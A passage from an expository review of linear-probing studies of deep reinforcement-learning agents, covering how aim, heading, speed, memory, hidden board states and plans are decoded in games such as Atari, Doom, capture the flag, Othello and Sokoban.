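PPO mainly trains a network to choose good actions, whereas DQN trains one to estimate the value of every action. In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) tested whether this difference changes how networks represent states. They trained a DQN and a PPO network with the same hidden layers to find the goal in a maze seen from above, and both succeeded.

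The PPO network gave similar representations to maze positions with the same best action, such as "go left", even if one was near the goal and the other far away. The DQN network gave similar representations to positions that pose the same problem once the actions are relabelled. For example, moving right from a position one step to the left of the goal is equivalent to moving up from a position one step below it.

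Only 5% of the pairs of positions with the same best action were also equivalent in DQN's sense, so PPO's grouping was not a side effect of DQN's. Halvagal and colleagues trained a third network with a method that estimates values, like DQN, but learns from its current play, like PPO. It grouped positions as DQN did, which suggests that the training objective caused the difference between DQN and PPO.

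The PPO agents may have scored low on the Atari benchmark because their networks group screens by the best action. Two screens where the best action is "left" can then have similar activations even when the player is in different places. Halvagal and colleagues measured similarity but did not fit probes for game variables, so this explanation is untested.

The PPO scores may not carry over to DQN, which could lose different information. Halvagal and colleagues found the same general pattern in Pong, where flipping the screen from top to bottom and swapping "up" with "down" leaves the problem essentially unchanged. If a DQN gave a screen and its mirror image identical representations, those representations would not show whether the ball was high or low. The network would also assign "up" the same value on both screens, although moving up might save the point on one and lose it on the other.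 To play well, it has to keep some difference between the screens in its dense layer, and a linear probe may be able to decode the ball's height from that difference.

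## Aim, heading and speed

The bet also covered some equivalent of a shot's aim. Whether a linear probe can find it depends largely on how aim is defined, because some definitions are no more complicated than a position, while others require trigonometry or a record of past frames.

### Aim as a difference between two columns

In Space Invaders a shot travels straight up, so the simplest measure of aim is the enemy's column minus the cannon's. Like any signed gap, it is linearly decodable whenever both columns are:

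ê − ĉ = (w_e − w_c) · h + (b_e − b_c)

Here ê and ĉ are the predicted columns of the enemy and the cannon, and h is the list of activations. With ridge regression, fitting a separate probe to the difference between the columns gives exactly the same answer as subtracting the two predictions, as long as every probe uses the same frames and the same penalty.

The R² for the difference can still be much lower. Suppose each column has a standard deviation of 46 pixels and each probe has a typical error of 10 pixels, so that each probe's R² is 1 − 100/2,116 = 0.95. If the two errors are independent, the typical error of the difference is √(100 + 100), or about 14 pixels. A skilled player keeps the cannon near the target's column, so the difference might have a standard deviation of only 15 pixels, which gives an R² of 1 − 200/225 = 0.11. The better the agent aims, the less the difference varies,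 so the same probe errors give a lower R².

A layer can also represent only the difference between the two columns. Probes for each column then make large errors, but the errors are equal and cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

The miss distance, which accounts for the enemy's movement while the shot is in flight, is also a weighted sum of positions and speed as long as the enemies stay at one height. Once they descend, it includes the product of speed and height, which a linear probe cannot compute from separate values of speed and height.

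### Bearings on a map and offsets on a screen

Some shooters show the battlefield from above and let the player fire in any direction, which makes aim an angle. Suppose the enemy is dx to the right of the player and dy above, and the player faces in direction θ. Then

aiming error = atan2(dy, dx) − θ

The function atan2 is a form of the arctangent that returns the direction of a point over the full circle, here measured anticlockwise from the right. It is not a weighted sum. The linear formula 45 + 45 × (dy − dx) gives the right bearing for the first three enemies in this table and fails for the other two:

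| dx | dy | True bearing | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0° | 0° |
| 0 | 1 | 90° | 90° |
| 1 | 1 | 45° | 45° |
| 2 | 0 | 0° | −45° |
| 0 | 2 | 90° | 135° |

Moving an enemy twice as far away in the same direction leaves its bearing unchanged but changes the result of a linear formula based on its position. A linear probe may therefore miss the bearing even if other linear probes decode both positions and the player's heading perfectly. A researcher could calculate the bearing from those decoded values, but that would not show that the network calculates it.

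A first-person view removes most of this difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom* (2016) explains that each Doom frame is a perspective projection of the world from the agent's position. Whatever the player faces appears in the centre, so the game has in effect already subtracted the heading, and the horizontal aiming error is the enemy's offset from the centre of the screen.

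This offset is in pixels, but near the centre it is almost proportional to the angle. Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Doom agent on pictures 108 pixels wide that covered a field of view of 108 degrees. For a perspective picture of that size,

angle = arctan(offset / 54 × tan 54°)

A pixel covers about 1.5 degrees at the centre of the picture and about half a degree near the edge. An enemy 10 pixels from the centre is 14.3 degrees off, compared with 14.6 if every pixel covered the same angle as one at the centre.

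The offset is enough to aim a weapon that hits instantly. In one of Lample and Chaplot's two tasks, however, the agent had only a rocket launcher, which fires slow projectiles. It had to aim ahead of a moving enemy, so the full aiming error again depended on speed and distance.

### Why an angle needs two probes

The directions 359° and 1° are two degrees apart, but their ordinary average is 180°, which is the opposite direction. When a player turns past 0°, the picture and the activations may barely change while the label jumps by 358°. A linear probe cannot reproduce this jump unless the activations jump too.

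The usual remedy is to train one probe on the angle's cosine and another on its sine, both of which change smoothly all the way round. The researcher then recovers the angle from the two predictions:

predicted angle = atan2(predicted sine, predicted cosine)

For 359° and 1°, the cosines are both 0.9998 and the sines are −0.017 and 0.017. Averaging each pair and applying atan2 gives 0°, the correct midpoint. The squares of the predicted sine and cosine do not have to sum to 1. For example, a predicted sine of −0.2 and cosine of 0.6 give an angle of about 342°.

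The error should also allow for the wrap:

error = min(|d|, 360° − |d|)

where d is the predicted angle minus the true one. If the true heading is 350°, a prediction of 342° is 8 degrees off. The average error in degrees is easier to interpret than separate R² values for the sine and cosine. When headings are spread evenly round the circle, guessing gives an average error of 90 degrees.

Using sines and cosines does not make every angle accessible to a linear probe. If β is the enemy's bearing on the map, the sine of the aiming error is

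sin(β − θ) = sin β cos θ − cos β sin θ

which contains products. A layer can therefore give a linear probe both the bearing and the heading without giving it the difference between them.

### Speed needs more than one picture

A single frame does not show motion, which is why DQN receives four. A probe can compute a ball's horizontal velocity by subtracting its column in the previous frame from its column in the newest one, provided the layer represents the two columns separately. If the ball has been at columns 20, 22, 24 and 26, its velocity is 2 pixels per frame. If it has just bounced and the columns are 22, 24, 26 and 24, the last two columns give −2, while the average change across all four frames is +0.67, which has the wrong sign.

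Velocity calculated by subtracting one decoded position from the next is more sensitive to errors than position is. Suppose a probe locates a ball with a typical error of 1 pixel, and the ball's column has a standard deviation of 46 pixels. The R² for position is then 0.9995. If the ball moves at either +2 or −2 pixels per picture and the position errors are independent, the velocity has a variance of 4 and an error variance of 2, so its R² is only 0.5.

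A probe can also predict speed without any information about motion. The enemies in Space Invaders speed up gradually, so a probe can estimate their speed from their number and height in a single frame. A useful control is a second probe that receives only those two quantities. If the probe on the hidden layer does no better, its score is not evidence that the network represents motion.

*Recurrent* networks can work out speed without stacked pictures, because they carry some activations from one step to the next and can combine past and present positions. Lample and Chaplot used an LSTM, a common recurrent design, and gave it one picture at a time.

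Cross and colleagues included the ball's velocity in their brain-scanning study of Pong, but only as part of a combined distance, so their results do not show how well a probe could decode velocity alone.

### On-screen enemies, traffic and footballers

In *Learning Task-Independent Game State Representations from Unlabeled Images* (2022), Trivedi, Makantasis and colleagues probed encoders on three 3D games: VizDoom, the driving simulator CARLA and Google Research Football. These encoders, like the ones Anand and colleagues tested on Atari, did not play the games. Each was a ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, with 2,048 output activations.

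The researchers trained encoders on 50,000 frames per game using three methods. SimCLR trains an encoder to give two altered versions of the same frame similar representations and different frames dissimilar ones. BYOL uses only the matching pairs, and SwAV groups similar frames into clusters. The researchers compared these encoders with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. They then fitted linear probes on another 10,000 to 20,108 frames per game. Each entry below gives the average R² over a game's variables, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

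| Encoder | VizDoom, 12 variables | CARLA, 7 variables | Football, 94 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.68 (0.42–0.78) | 0.59 (0.52–0.63) | 0.11 (0.08–0.19) |
| SimCLR | 0.77 (0.55–0.86) | 0.83 (0.79–0.88) | 0.20 (0.16–0.22) |
| BYOL | 0.81 (0.54–0.91) | 0.89 (0.85–0.93) | 0.23 (0.21–0.26) |
| SwAV | 0.64 (0.42–0.76) | 0.82 (0.71–0.88) | 0.27 (0.22–0.32) |

The VizDoom variables nearly measure aim. They give the on-screen position and size of the nearest enemy in each of three parts of the screen, the left 40%, the middle 20% and the right 40%. The horizontal position of the enemy in the middle part is the aiming error plus a constant. Trivedi and colleagues did not publish R² for each variable, but with BYOL the R² for this position must lie between 0.54 and 0.91.

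If the enemies in the middle were spread evenly over that 80-pixel-wide strip, those scores would correspond to typical errors of about 16 and 7 pixels, or roughly 6 and 3 degrees in a 108-degree view. That is accurate enough to turn towards an enemy but perhaps not to hit a distant one. The probes' task was also easier than a player's, because the researchers left out frames in which a variable had no value, such as those with no visible enemy.

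In CARLA, the variables were the distance and direction of nearby vehicles and the curvature of the road relative to the car's steering. BYOL's largest gain over the ImageNet encoder was for curvature, where its R² was about 65% higher.

The football variables include the direction of movement of each of the 22 players and the ball, split into separate components along each axis, which avoids the wrap-around problem. No variable scored above 0.32 with any encoder, so none of these directions could be decoded linearly with much accuracy. The encoders received one frame at a time, and many of the players were off screen.

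*Towards General Game Representations*, a follow-up by the same group, compared a vision transformer, a different type of image network, trained on ImageNet with an untrained version as a control. The untrained version's average R² was lower by 24% in football and 23% in VizDoom, but by only 2.5% in CARLA. Training may therefore contribute little to the high CARLA scores. The follow-up also tested a probe on the transformer's attention map, which shows which parts of the picture the network weights most heavily. R² for VizDoom fell by 30%. The researchers suggest that the map locates objects but does not distinguish their types, and playing a shooter requires knowing which objects are enemies.

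### A Doom agent trained to detect enemies

The VizDoom frames came from games played by Lample and Chaplot's agent, Arnold, but Trivedi and colleagues did not probe Arnold's network. Lample and Chaplot had given that network some help in recognising enemies.

Lample and Chaplot's initial agent learned from reward alone. In deathmatches, where players score by killing opponents, it fired constantly, relying on chance to hit them. A small penalty for using ammunition didn't change this, and a large one made the agent stop firing altogether. They concluded that the agent could not detect enemies accurately.

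They modified the game engine to list the objects visible in each frame. They then added a branch with a 512-unit layer that used the convolutional layers' output to predict whether an enemy was on the screen. Training adjusted the shared convolutional layers to improve both this prediction and the action values. Labels for many objects were available, but they used only the one for enemy presence, and the agent did not receive that label during testing.

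After 65 hours of training, the best kill-to-death ratio was over 4.0 with the enemy label and under 2.0 without it. An agent given a separate network's predictions as an extra input did not outperform the original agent, which suggests that the improvement came from changing the shared layers.

The branch detected enemies with 90% accuracy. This is not comparable to a probe's score, because the labels also trained the layers underneath. The improvement in play suggests that 65 hours of training on reward alone had produced a poor representation of enemies. Freezing the reward-only network and fitting a probe for enemy presence would have tested this directly.

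Lample and Chaplot also tried a version with stacked frames. It had to predict whether an enemy was in the newest frame, regardless of the earlier ones, and its accuracy never exceeded 70%. Stacking can therefore provide information about motion while making it harder to decode what is on the screen now.

Their agent's controls also limited how precisely it needed to represent aim. Aiming sometimes requires a turn of a few degrees, but an agent that repeats each action over too many frames turns too far. They found that skipping four frames between decisions best balanced accurate control and fast training.

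None of these studies decoded the aiming error from the layers of an agent that plays a shooter. A researcher could do this with existing methods by recording Arnold's activations, labelling each frame with the nearest enemy's offset from the centre and fitting a linear probe. Fitting the same kind of probe to the pixels, an untrained network and the reward-only agent would show how much each kind of training contributed.

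### Heading and goal direction in navigation agents

Researchers have also decoded directions from agents that navigate mazes. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, first trained a recurrent network to track its position and heading from its forward speed and rate of turning at each step. If it started at 90° and turned 10° at each of three steps, the correct heading was 120°. This network received speed as an input, whereas a network playing Atari has to infer it from successive positions.

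The training targets for heading were the activations of 12 simulated cells, each with a preferred direction μ_i:

target_i = exp(κ cos(θ − μ_i)) / Σ_j exp(κ cos(θ − μ_j))

The constant κ sets how narrowly each cell responds. The encoding is a place code for angles, and it handles the wrap-around at 360° because cos 359° equals cos 1°. After training, 10.2% of the 512 units in an intermediate layer resembled head-direction cells, brain cells that respond when an animal faces a particular way. Banino and colleagues trained the network to predict heading, so this result does not show that training on reward would have produced such units.

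They then built an agent that explored mazes in first person. A second recurrent network chose the agent's actions and learned from reward. It received the first network's current activations and a copy of those recorded when the agent last reached the goal. The researchers used ridge regression to decode the distance and direction to the goal from this second network, although they had not trained it on either. The probes predicted the sine and cosine of the direction, and the researchers tested them soon after the agent had moved to a random new place.

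The probes were scored by correlation, not in degrees. In mazes with several rooms, the correlation for goal direction was 0.66 higher than in a standard agent trained without the navigation network. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the standard agent's was at most 0.34. Correlation is also more lenient than R², because it ignores errors of scale and offset. A linear probe could therefore recover little about the goal's direction from the agent trained on reward alone.

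The decoded direction was relative to the maze, not to the way the agent was facing. The agent would still have to subtract its heading from this direction to get the angle it needed to turn, as in the map-view shooter.

Banino and colleagues also tested whether the agent used its goal information. When they replaced the stored goal activations with those for another place, the agent went straight to that place and circled it. Silencing the quarter of the goal units with the most grid-like activity cut the average score to 126.1, compared with 152.5 after silencing a random quarter. The correlation for decoded distance was also lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.45.

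Specialised training may not always be necessary. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* reports that recurrent agents spontaneously developed modules for heading directly towards a goal and for following learned transitions between places.

### Future paths in driving policies

In a driving policy, present speed may be of little interest to a researcher because the policy receives it as an input. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, instead decoded where vehicles would be one to four seconds later. For a vehicle that keeps its speed v and heading θ, the position after t seconds is

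(x + v × t × cos θ, y + v × t × sin θ)

Speed and heading are multiplied together here, so a linear probe that succeeds on a hidden layer may perform poorly on separate measurements of the two.

Jeon and colleagues divided a 100-by-100-metre square around the car into 64 cells and trained linear probes to predict which cell a vehicle would occupy. The policies they tested included one that imitated recorded drivers and one trained with PPO. The table shows how much higher the F1 score was for a probe on the policy's activations than for a probe on its raw input.

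| Policy | Vehicle | One second ahead | Four seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, 80,000 scenes | Own car | +0.17 | +0.18 |
| Imitation, 80,000 scenes | Other vehicles | +0.06 | +0.02 |
| PPO, 10,000 scenes | Own car | +0.29 | +0.28 |
| PPO, 10,000 scenes | Other vehicles | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The imitation policy's F1 scores were above 0.5 for its own car's path but below 0.1 for other vehicles' paths. A policy chooses its own car's path, so its layers are more likely to contain that path. But the cells are 12.5 metres wide and a prediction in a neighbouring cell counts as wrong, so the policy may still represent roughly where the other vehicles are going.

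The imitation policy received five time steps as input, while the PPO policy received only one. Jeon and colleagues suggest this may be why the PPO policy carries little information about the more distant future. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a PPO policy with the same input but only 100 training scenes had an advantage of 0.06 over its raw input at four seconds.

Before collisions, the probe's signal for nearby vehicles in the imitation policy became clearly concentrated around the car only in the last second, too late to avoid a crash.

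One experiment tested whether predictions about other vehicles affect the policy's own plan by adding a probe's weights for a chosen future position to another vehicle's activations. The car's own decoded path changed as intended in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy and 37 of 58 for the PPO policy. Because this change was measured with a second probe, the result shows that information about other vehicles influences the later layers, but not that the car would have steered differently.

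## Remembered positions, inferred boards and planned moves

A linear probe can often read a player's position from a hidden layer because the layer still contains a copy of the picture. This explanation doesn't apply to variables missing from the current input, such as the place an agent left a minute ago, a board it has never seen or a move it has not made yet. A successful probe for one of these is better evidence that the network has remembered or computed something. Controls still matter because a probe may predict the answer from something the input does show.

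### Memory in a capture-the-flag agent

DQN cannot remember anything older than its four stacked frames, so tests of memory require recurrent agents. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent agents at DeepMind to play capture the flag in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena. Each of two teams tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. When a player tags an opposing flag carrier, the flag drops and is "stray" until someone touches it. The agents saw the game in first person, so walls and distance could hide the flags and the other players.

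The strongest agent, FTW ("For The Win"), has two LSTMs. One updates at every step and the other only once every several steps, a design meant to encourage the use of memory. The agent can also store and recall past activations in a separate memory.

Jaderberg and colleagues wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the state of the game, such as "Do I have the flag?". They asked each one about five moments, from 20 frames before the present to 20 frames after it, for a total of 200 variables. For each variable, they fitted a linear probe to the activations of the two LSTMs on 4.5 million game situations, keeping whole episodes together when they split the data.

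They scored the probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a situation where the true answer is yes than to one where it is no. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect probe 100%. When the question was whether both flags were stray, the AUC was 91% for the FTW agent and 70% for a simpler agent trained against copies of itself. The FTW agent represented facts about the past particularly well.

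Not all of this requires memory, because the game displays the status of the flags on the screen. Jaderberg and colleagues examined which pixels most affected a unit that responded when an opponent held a flag. In one sequence, the unit was first sensitive to the opponent carrying the flag, then to the on-screen information after a player had tagged that opponent and the flag was back at its base. The simpler agent scored only 70% with the same display, so the display does not guarantee a good score.

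The questions about the future are also easier than they sound, because a probe could answer many of them from the present state alone. The agents received 15 observations a second, so if each frame is one observation, 20 frames last about 1.3 seconds, and a stray flag will often still be stray after that time.

Some of the knowledge was encoded in single units. The researchers looked for the unit and threshold that best separated "yes" from "no", and counted a unit as selective if this rule was right in more than 97% of 450,000 steps. The FTW agent had four such units and the simpler agent had two. One of the four was active only when the agent's teammate was holding the flag. This information could already be decoded from many units together after 45,000 training games, but the single unit appeared only at around 200,000 games. The 97% cutoff is a weaker test for rare situations, because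 always answering "no" is already right most of the time.

Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that these concepts emerged purely from reinforcement learning, since they never trained the agents to answer the questions. But the rewards were closely tied to the questions. They came from 13 events, including picking up a flag, a teammate capturing one and being tagged while carrying one. Tracking who holds each flag directly helps an agent estimate future reward from such events. All the agents also trained on two other tasks, predicting rewards and learning to change what appears on the screen. The result therefore shows that an agent can learn to represent variables its rewards depend on, with some help from other objectives.

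### Position in ForageWorld

An agent's own location is a harder test, because knowing it may be useful without directly earning a reward. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied this in ForageWorld, a game in which an agent searches a 96 by 96 grid for food and water while avoiding predators. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it, about 1% of the arena, and its reward depends on keeping its health, food, water and energy above half.

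The input does not include the agent's coordinates. To know where it is relative to its starting point, the agent has to add up its moves. After three steps right, two up and one left, for example, it is two squares to the right and two up. Memory was necessary in this game, since agents without a recurrent layer often became trapped in small loops and died much sooner.

The recurrent agents were trained with PPO and had 512 recurrent units. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted ridge regression probes to the first 75% of each episode and tested them on the rest. The probes used the current activations to predict the agent's position relative to its starting point up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future, with a smaller error than a baseline calculated from how far the agent moves on average. The same probe worked in many arenas. Probes for position relative to the agent's own orientation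 did no better than chance.

However, the researchers had also trained these agents to report their position. A small additional output predicted the agent's coordinates from the same 512 activations, and training reduced

loss = PPO loss + 0.025 × (squared distance between predicted and true position)

When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the second term, decoding accuracy fell to chance. The agents also performed worse without it in large arenas, but not in small ones.

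This is the clearest evidence so far against the idea that reward alone is enough. The two kinds of agent played the same game for the same rewards and differed only in this training objective. Knowing the position apparently helped in large arenas, so the agents could earn more reward by learning it, yet 3 billion steps of training without the objective did not make it linearly decodable. This also changes how to interpret the successful probes, which mostly recovered a variable that the researchers had supplied as a label, in the same coordinates. The objective covered only the present position, so the agents trained with it did learn something extra about past and future positions, but these are never far from the present one.

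The probe's failure on agents trained without the position objective also supports only a limited conclusion. Only a linear probe failed, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that removing the objective had little effect on how the agents moved around. Those agents may have represented position in a nonlinear form, or navigated by remembered surroundings without tracking coordinates. The probe was also fitted to the first three quarters of an episode and tested on the last, so it could fail if the network's encoding of position drifted, even if position was present throughout.

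The finding agrees with earlier results. Lample and Chaplot's Doom agent played much better once its training included labels for whether an enemy was present, and Banino and colleagues could decode little about the goal's direction from a standard agent trained on reward alone. In capture the flag, by contrast, picking up or losing a flag changed the reward immediately.

### Othello-GPT and the choice of coordinates

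In board games, a network can infer a state that it has never seen. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained on lists of legal moves in Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each new disc turns over the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The network receives only the list of squares played so far and predicts the next one. A disc can change colour many times, so the network has to work out the effects of a series of moves to determine what is on a given square.

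*Emergent World Beliefs* (Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Li and colleagues extracted the board from the network's activations with nonlinear probes, but that linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the network represented the board nonlinearly, or even that the nonlinear probes were computing much of it themselves. Nanda and colleagues then showed that linear probes also succeed when each disc is labelled "mine" or "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of black or white.

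The reason is algebraic. Let c be a disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white, and let t be the player about to move, +1 for Black and −1 for White. Then m = c × t is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("theirs").

| Player to move | Disc | t | m | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Black | White | +1 | −1 | −1 |
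| White | Black | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| White | White | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose a layer has one activation equal to m and another equal to t. A linear probe for "mine or theirs" only has to read off m. A linear probe for colour has to find weights for which

c = w₁m + w₂t + b

In the two rows with a black disc, the values of m add up to zero and so do the values of t, so the probe's two predictions add up to 2b. The same is true of the two rows with a white disc. But the correct answers add up to +2 for the black discs and −2 for the white ones, so no choice of weights works. If all four cases are equally common, the best the probe can do is predict 0 every time.

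A probe with two hidden units can solve the problem exactly:

c = max(0, m + t) + max(0, −m − t) − 1

This formula is right in all four rows, and it also gives 0 for an empty square, where m is 0. The probe recovers the colour by combining the disc's owner with whose turn it is, a step it needs only because the researcher asked for the colour.

Representing pieces as "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player about to move, suits a network that predicts both players' moves. The rules are the same for Black and White with the colours swapped, so one set of weights can find the legal moves for both players. If the network represented pieces as black or white instead, it would need to apply two versions of each rule.

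A linear probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong label. Training does not favor encoding an enemy's height from the top of the screen if only its height above the cannon affects the network's reward. Researchers can reduce this risk by probing for several versions of a variable, such as absolute and relative positions. They should use validation data to choose among the versions, as they do to choose a layer.

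Another check is to use the probe to change the network's activations. Li and colleagues altered Othello-GPT's activations until the probe's output changed to a different disc on one square. The network's predictions mostly changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply by moving the activations along the direction their linear probe had found for "mine" or "theirs". If the probe had only picked up a by-product of the move list, changing that direction should not have produced the right legal moves.

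Othello-GPT is strong evidence that a network can infer a hidden board and use it. It is weaker evidence about reward, because the network was trained to predict legal moves rather than to win. Kamel and colleagues report that Karvonen later extended the findings to chess, where a model trained on game records also represented the players' skill level.

### Cards that nobody can see

The network doesn't see the Othello board, but the moves determine it completely. In card games, the input often leaves several possibilities for the hidden cards, so a network can at best represent how likely each one is.

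Kamel and colleagues trained a transformer with GPT-2's architecture to fill in missing parts of the written records of more than two million simulated six-player poker hands. They then probed it for the rank of a player's cards, such as a pair or two pairs. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time, and a probe with a hidden layer about 98%.

The gap resembles the one in Othello, but the explanation may be different. A hand contains a pair when two cards match, and a weighted sum of facts about separate cards cannot determine whether two of them match. The linear probe's 80% therefore suggests that the transformer had already done some of this matching. The stronger probe could have done the rest itself. It was most accurate on the transformer's early layers, before the network could do much to combine the cards. Unlike in Othello, no one has found a relabelling that closes the gap.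 The simulated data contained too few straights and flushes to probe for them properly.

Hand rank follows from cards that are in the record. *Equity*, a hand's estimated chance of winning, also depends on the opponents' hidden cards. For this test, Kamel and colleagues hid every private card except the first player's, then used a nonlinear probe to predict equity. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with equity estimates from simulated games, so they account for at most about 35% (0.59²) of the variation in equity. The simulated players had used equity estimates to choose their actions, so something like equity would be useful to a network trained on their games. But the probe could also have used clues from the bets. A control probe that received only the visible cards and the bets would show how much the transformer had added.

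Haile (2026), in *SkyNet*, probed agents that play the card game Skyjo to win. Each player has 12 cards, most of them face-down at the start, and tries to finish with the lowest total. Players do not know the values of even their own face-down cards. Haile compared MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm that plans with a learned model of the game, with a version called SkyNet. SkyNet also trained to predict the winner and the final ranking, and it received information about whose point of view to take. At its peak, SkyNet won 75.3% of 1,000 games against MuZero.

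Haile fitted ridge regression to activations from 44,179 decisions in 150 games. For the number of face-down cards, R² was 0.75 with MuZero and 0.85 with SkyNet. Scores were much lower for hidden values. With SkyNet, R² was 0.076 for the total of a player's own face-down cards and 0.168 for the opponent's total. Both scores were zero or negative with MuZero, and also with SkyNet before it received the information about point of view.

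Haile reads these figures as linear traces of hidden information, but a probe could predict the hidden total from the number of face-down cards alone. The 150 cards in a Skyjo deck add up to 760, so the average card is worth about 5.1 points, and

expected hidden total ≈ 5.1 × number of face-down cards

If a player is equally likely to have any number of face-down cards from 0 to 10, this formula gives an R² of about 0.74, without any knowledge of the cards themselves. The actual scores, 0.076 and 0.168, are far lower, even though the number of face-down cards was easy to decode. Overfitting or the way Haile defined the totals may have lowered them, but either way they are not good evidence that SkyNet infers which cards are hidden. It could do so only by remembering which cards have already appeared, because no player has seen the face-down cards and nobody's moves can reveal them.

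### Plans in Sokoban agents

A plan is also absent from the input. In the Sokoban study by Bush and colleagues, the board shows walls, boxes and targets, but not which way the agent will push each box. For each square, the researchers probed for the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. They could assign these labels only after an episode had ended, because the labels depend on what the agent did later.

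The agent has three recurrent convolutional layers and passes each observation through them three times before acting. Each layer keeps the layout of the board. Linear probes on the layers' activations scored far higher than probes on the raw board, with similar results for all three layers. The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, with an occasional missing step.

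Sokoban has no chance events, so a powerful enough probe could in theory solve the puzzle from the board and predict the agent's path by itself, but a small linear probe that covers a single square cannot do this. Bush and colleagues also made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. The probes' F1 scores rose over these passes even though the board did not change, so the improvement must have come from the agent's own computation.

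The decoded paths also suggested that the agent formed its plan by extending routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, sometimes several at once. In a few examples, it seemed to drop a route that could not work and replace it with a longer one.

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction to a square at the start of the long one. If w is the list of weights for a direction and g the activations at a square, the probe's score for that direction is w · g, and adding w raises it to

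w · (g + w) = w · g + ‖w‖²

In one set of 200 levels the agent had two possible routes, and in another set a box had two. An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, along with those for a control that used random weights of a similar size.

| Layer | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
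|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights sometimes worked too, but their success rate varied widely from one set to another. Disturbing the squares on the short route may be enough to make the agent avoid it. The clearest result is for boxes in the third layer, where the probe's weights worked four times out of five and random weights almost never did.

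Evidence from training supports the same conclusion. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps. Extra time began to help the agent solve more levels only once the probes could decode its plans reasonably well.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied the same kind of agent on harder levels. Their probes could predict the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also used a more precise intervention. Instead of always adding the full list of weights, they changed the activations just enough to raise the probe's score to a chosen level α:

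g′ = g + w × max(0, α − w · g) / ‖w‖²

If w is (3, 4) and g is (1, 1), for example, the score is 7 and ‖w‖² is 25. Adding w in full gives a score of 32. With α = 30, the intervention adds only 0.92w, which brings the score to exactly 30. If the score is already above 30, it changes nothing. They also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

| Variable | F1 | Interventions that worked | At least one of the alternatives worked |
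|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box from each square | 0.864 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent from each square | 0.723 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 0.742 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 0.543 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent's direction and the next box are fairly easy to decode, but changing their representations had little effect. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the box directions are the agent's real plan, because they contain most of the information needed to solve a level.

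They suggest that many interventions on boxes failed because the new direction would have left the box stuck against a wall, which the agent avoided, so they also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked. But three attempts are more likely to produce a success than one, whatever causes the failures. If each attempt independently worked 49.3% of the time, at least one would work in 87% of cases. The same calculation gives 20%, 16% and 13% for the other rows, almost exactly the reported figures. The last column is therefore not evidence that avoiding dead ends explains the failures.

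Bush and colleagues could change the agent's own route in over 90% of attempts, but Taufeeque and colleagues could do so in only 7%. The levels probably explain much of the difference. In the first study, a short and a long route led to the same boxes, so the agent could take the long one without changing the rest of its plan. In a hard level, a different step often conflicts with the planned pushes. Taufeeque and colleagues also changed only the square where the agent or box currently was, and they acknowledge that the rest of the board still contained the old plan.

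The researchers also disagree about search. Bush and colleagues argue that the agent compares possible plans in a process resembling a search from both ends. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They looked for a representation of each plan's value and found none, though they have low confidence in this negative result. The evidence that a plan guides the agent is much stronger than the evidence that the agent chooses between plans. An agent that improved a single plan step by step using rules of thumb could produce much the same decoded paths.

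The agent also seems to have learned when it needs more time. At the start of a level, it sometimes just moves in a circle, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that its decoded plan changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. Some of this gain came from avoiding serious early mistakes, such as pushing the first box too soon, and the researchers suggest that the agent also used the extra time to form a more complete plan.

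In a final test, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to choose the agent's moves. The agent's last layers accept only 10-by-10 boards, the size it was trained on, but its recurrent layers work on boards of any size. The researchers replaced the last layers with probes that read actions from the recurrent layers. The combined system could solve much larger puzzles, including one of 13 by 17 squares, so the decoded information was complete enough to play from.

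## What depth adds and what it removes

The 2015 bet was conditional on the network having enough depth. Extra layers should help most with a variable that takes several steps to compute, but for one already visible on the screen, they may only add chances to lose that information.

### How layers build up a relation

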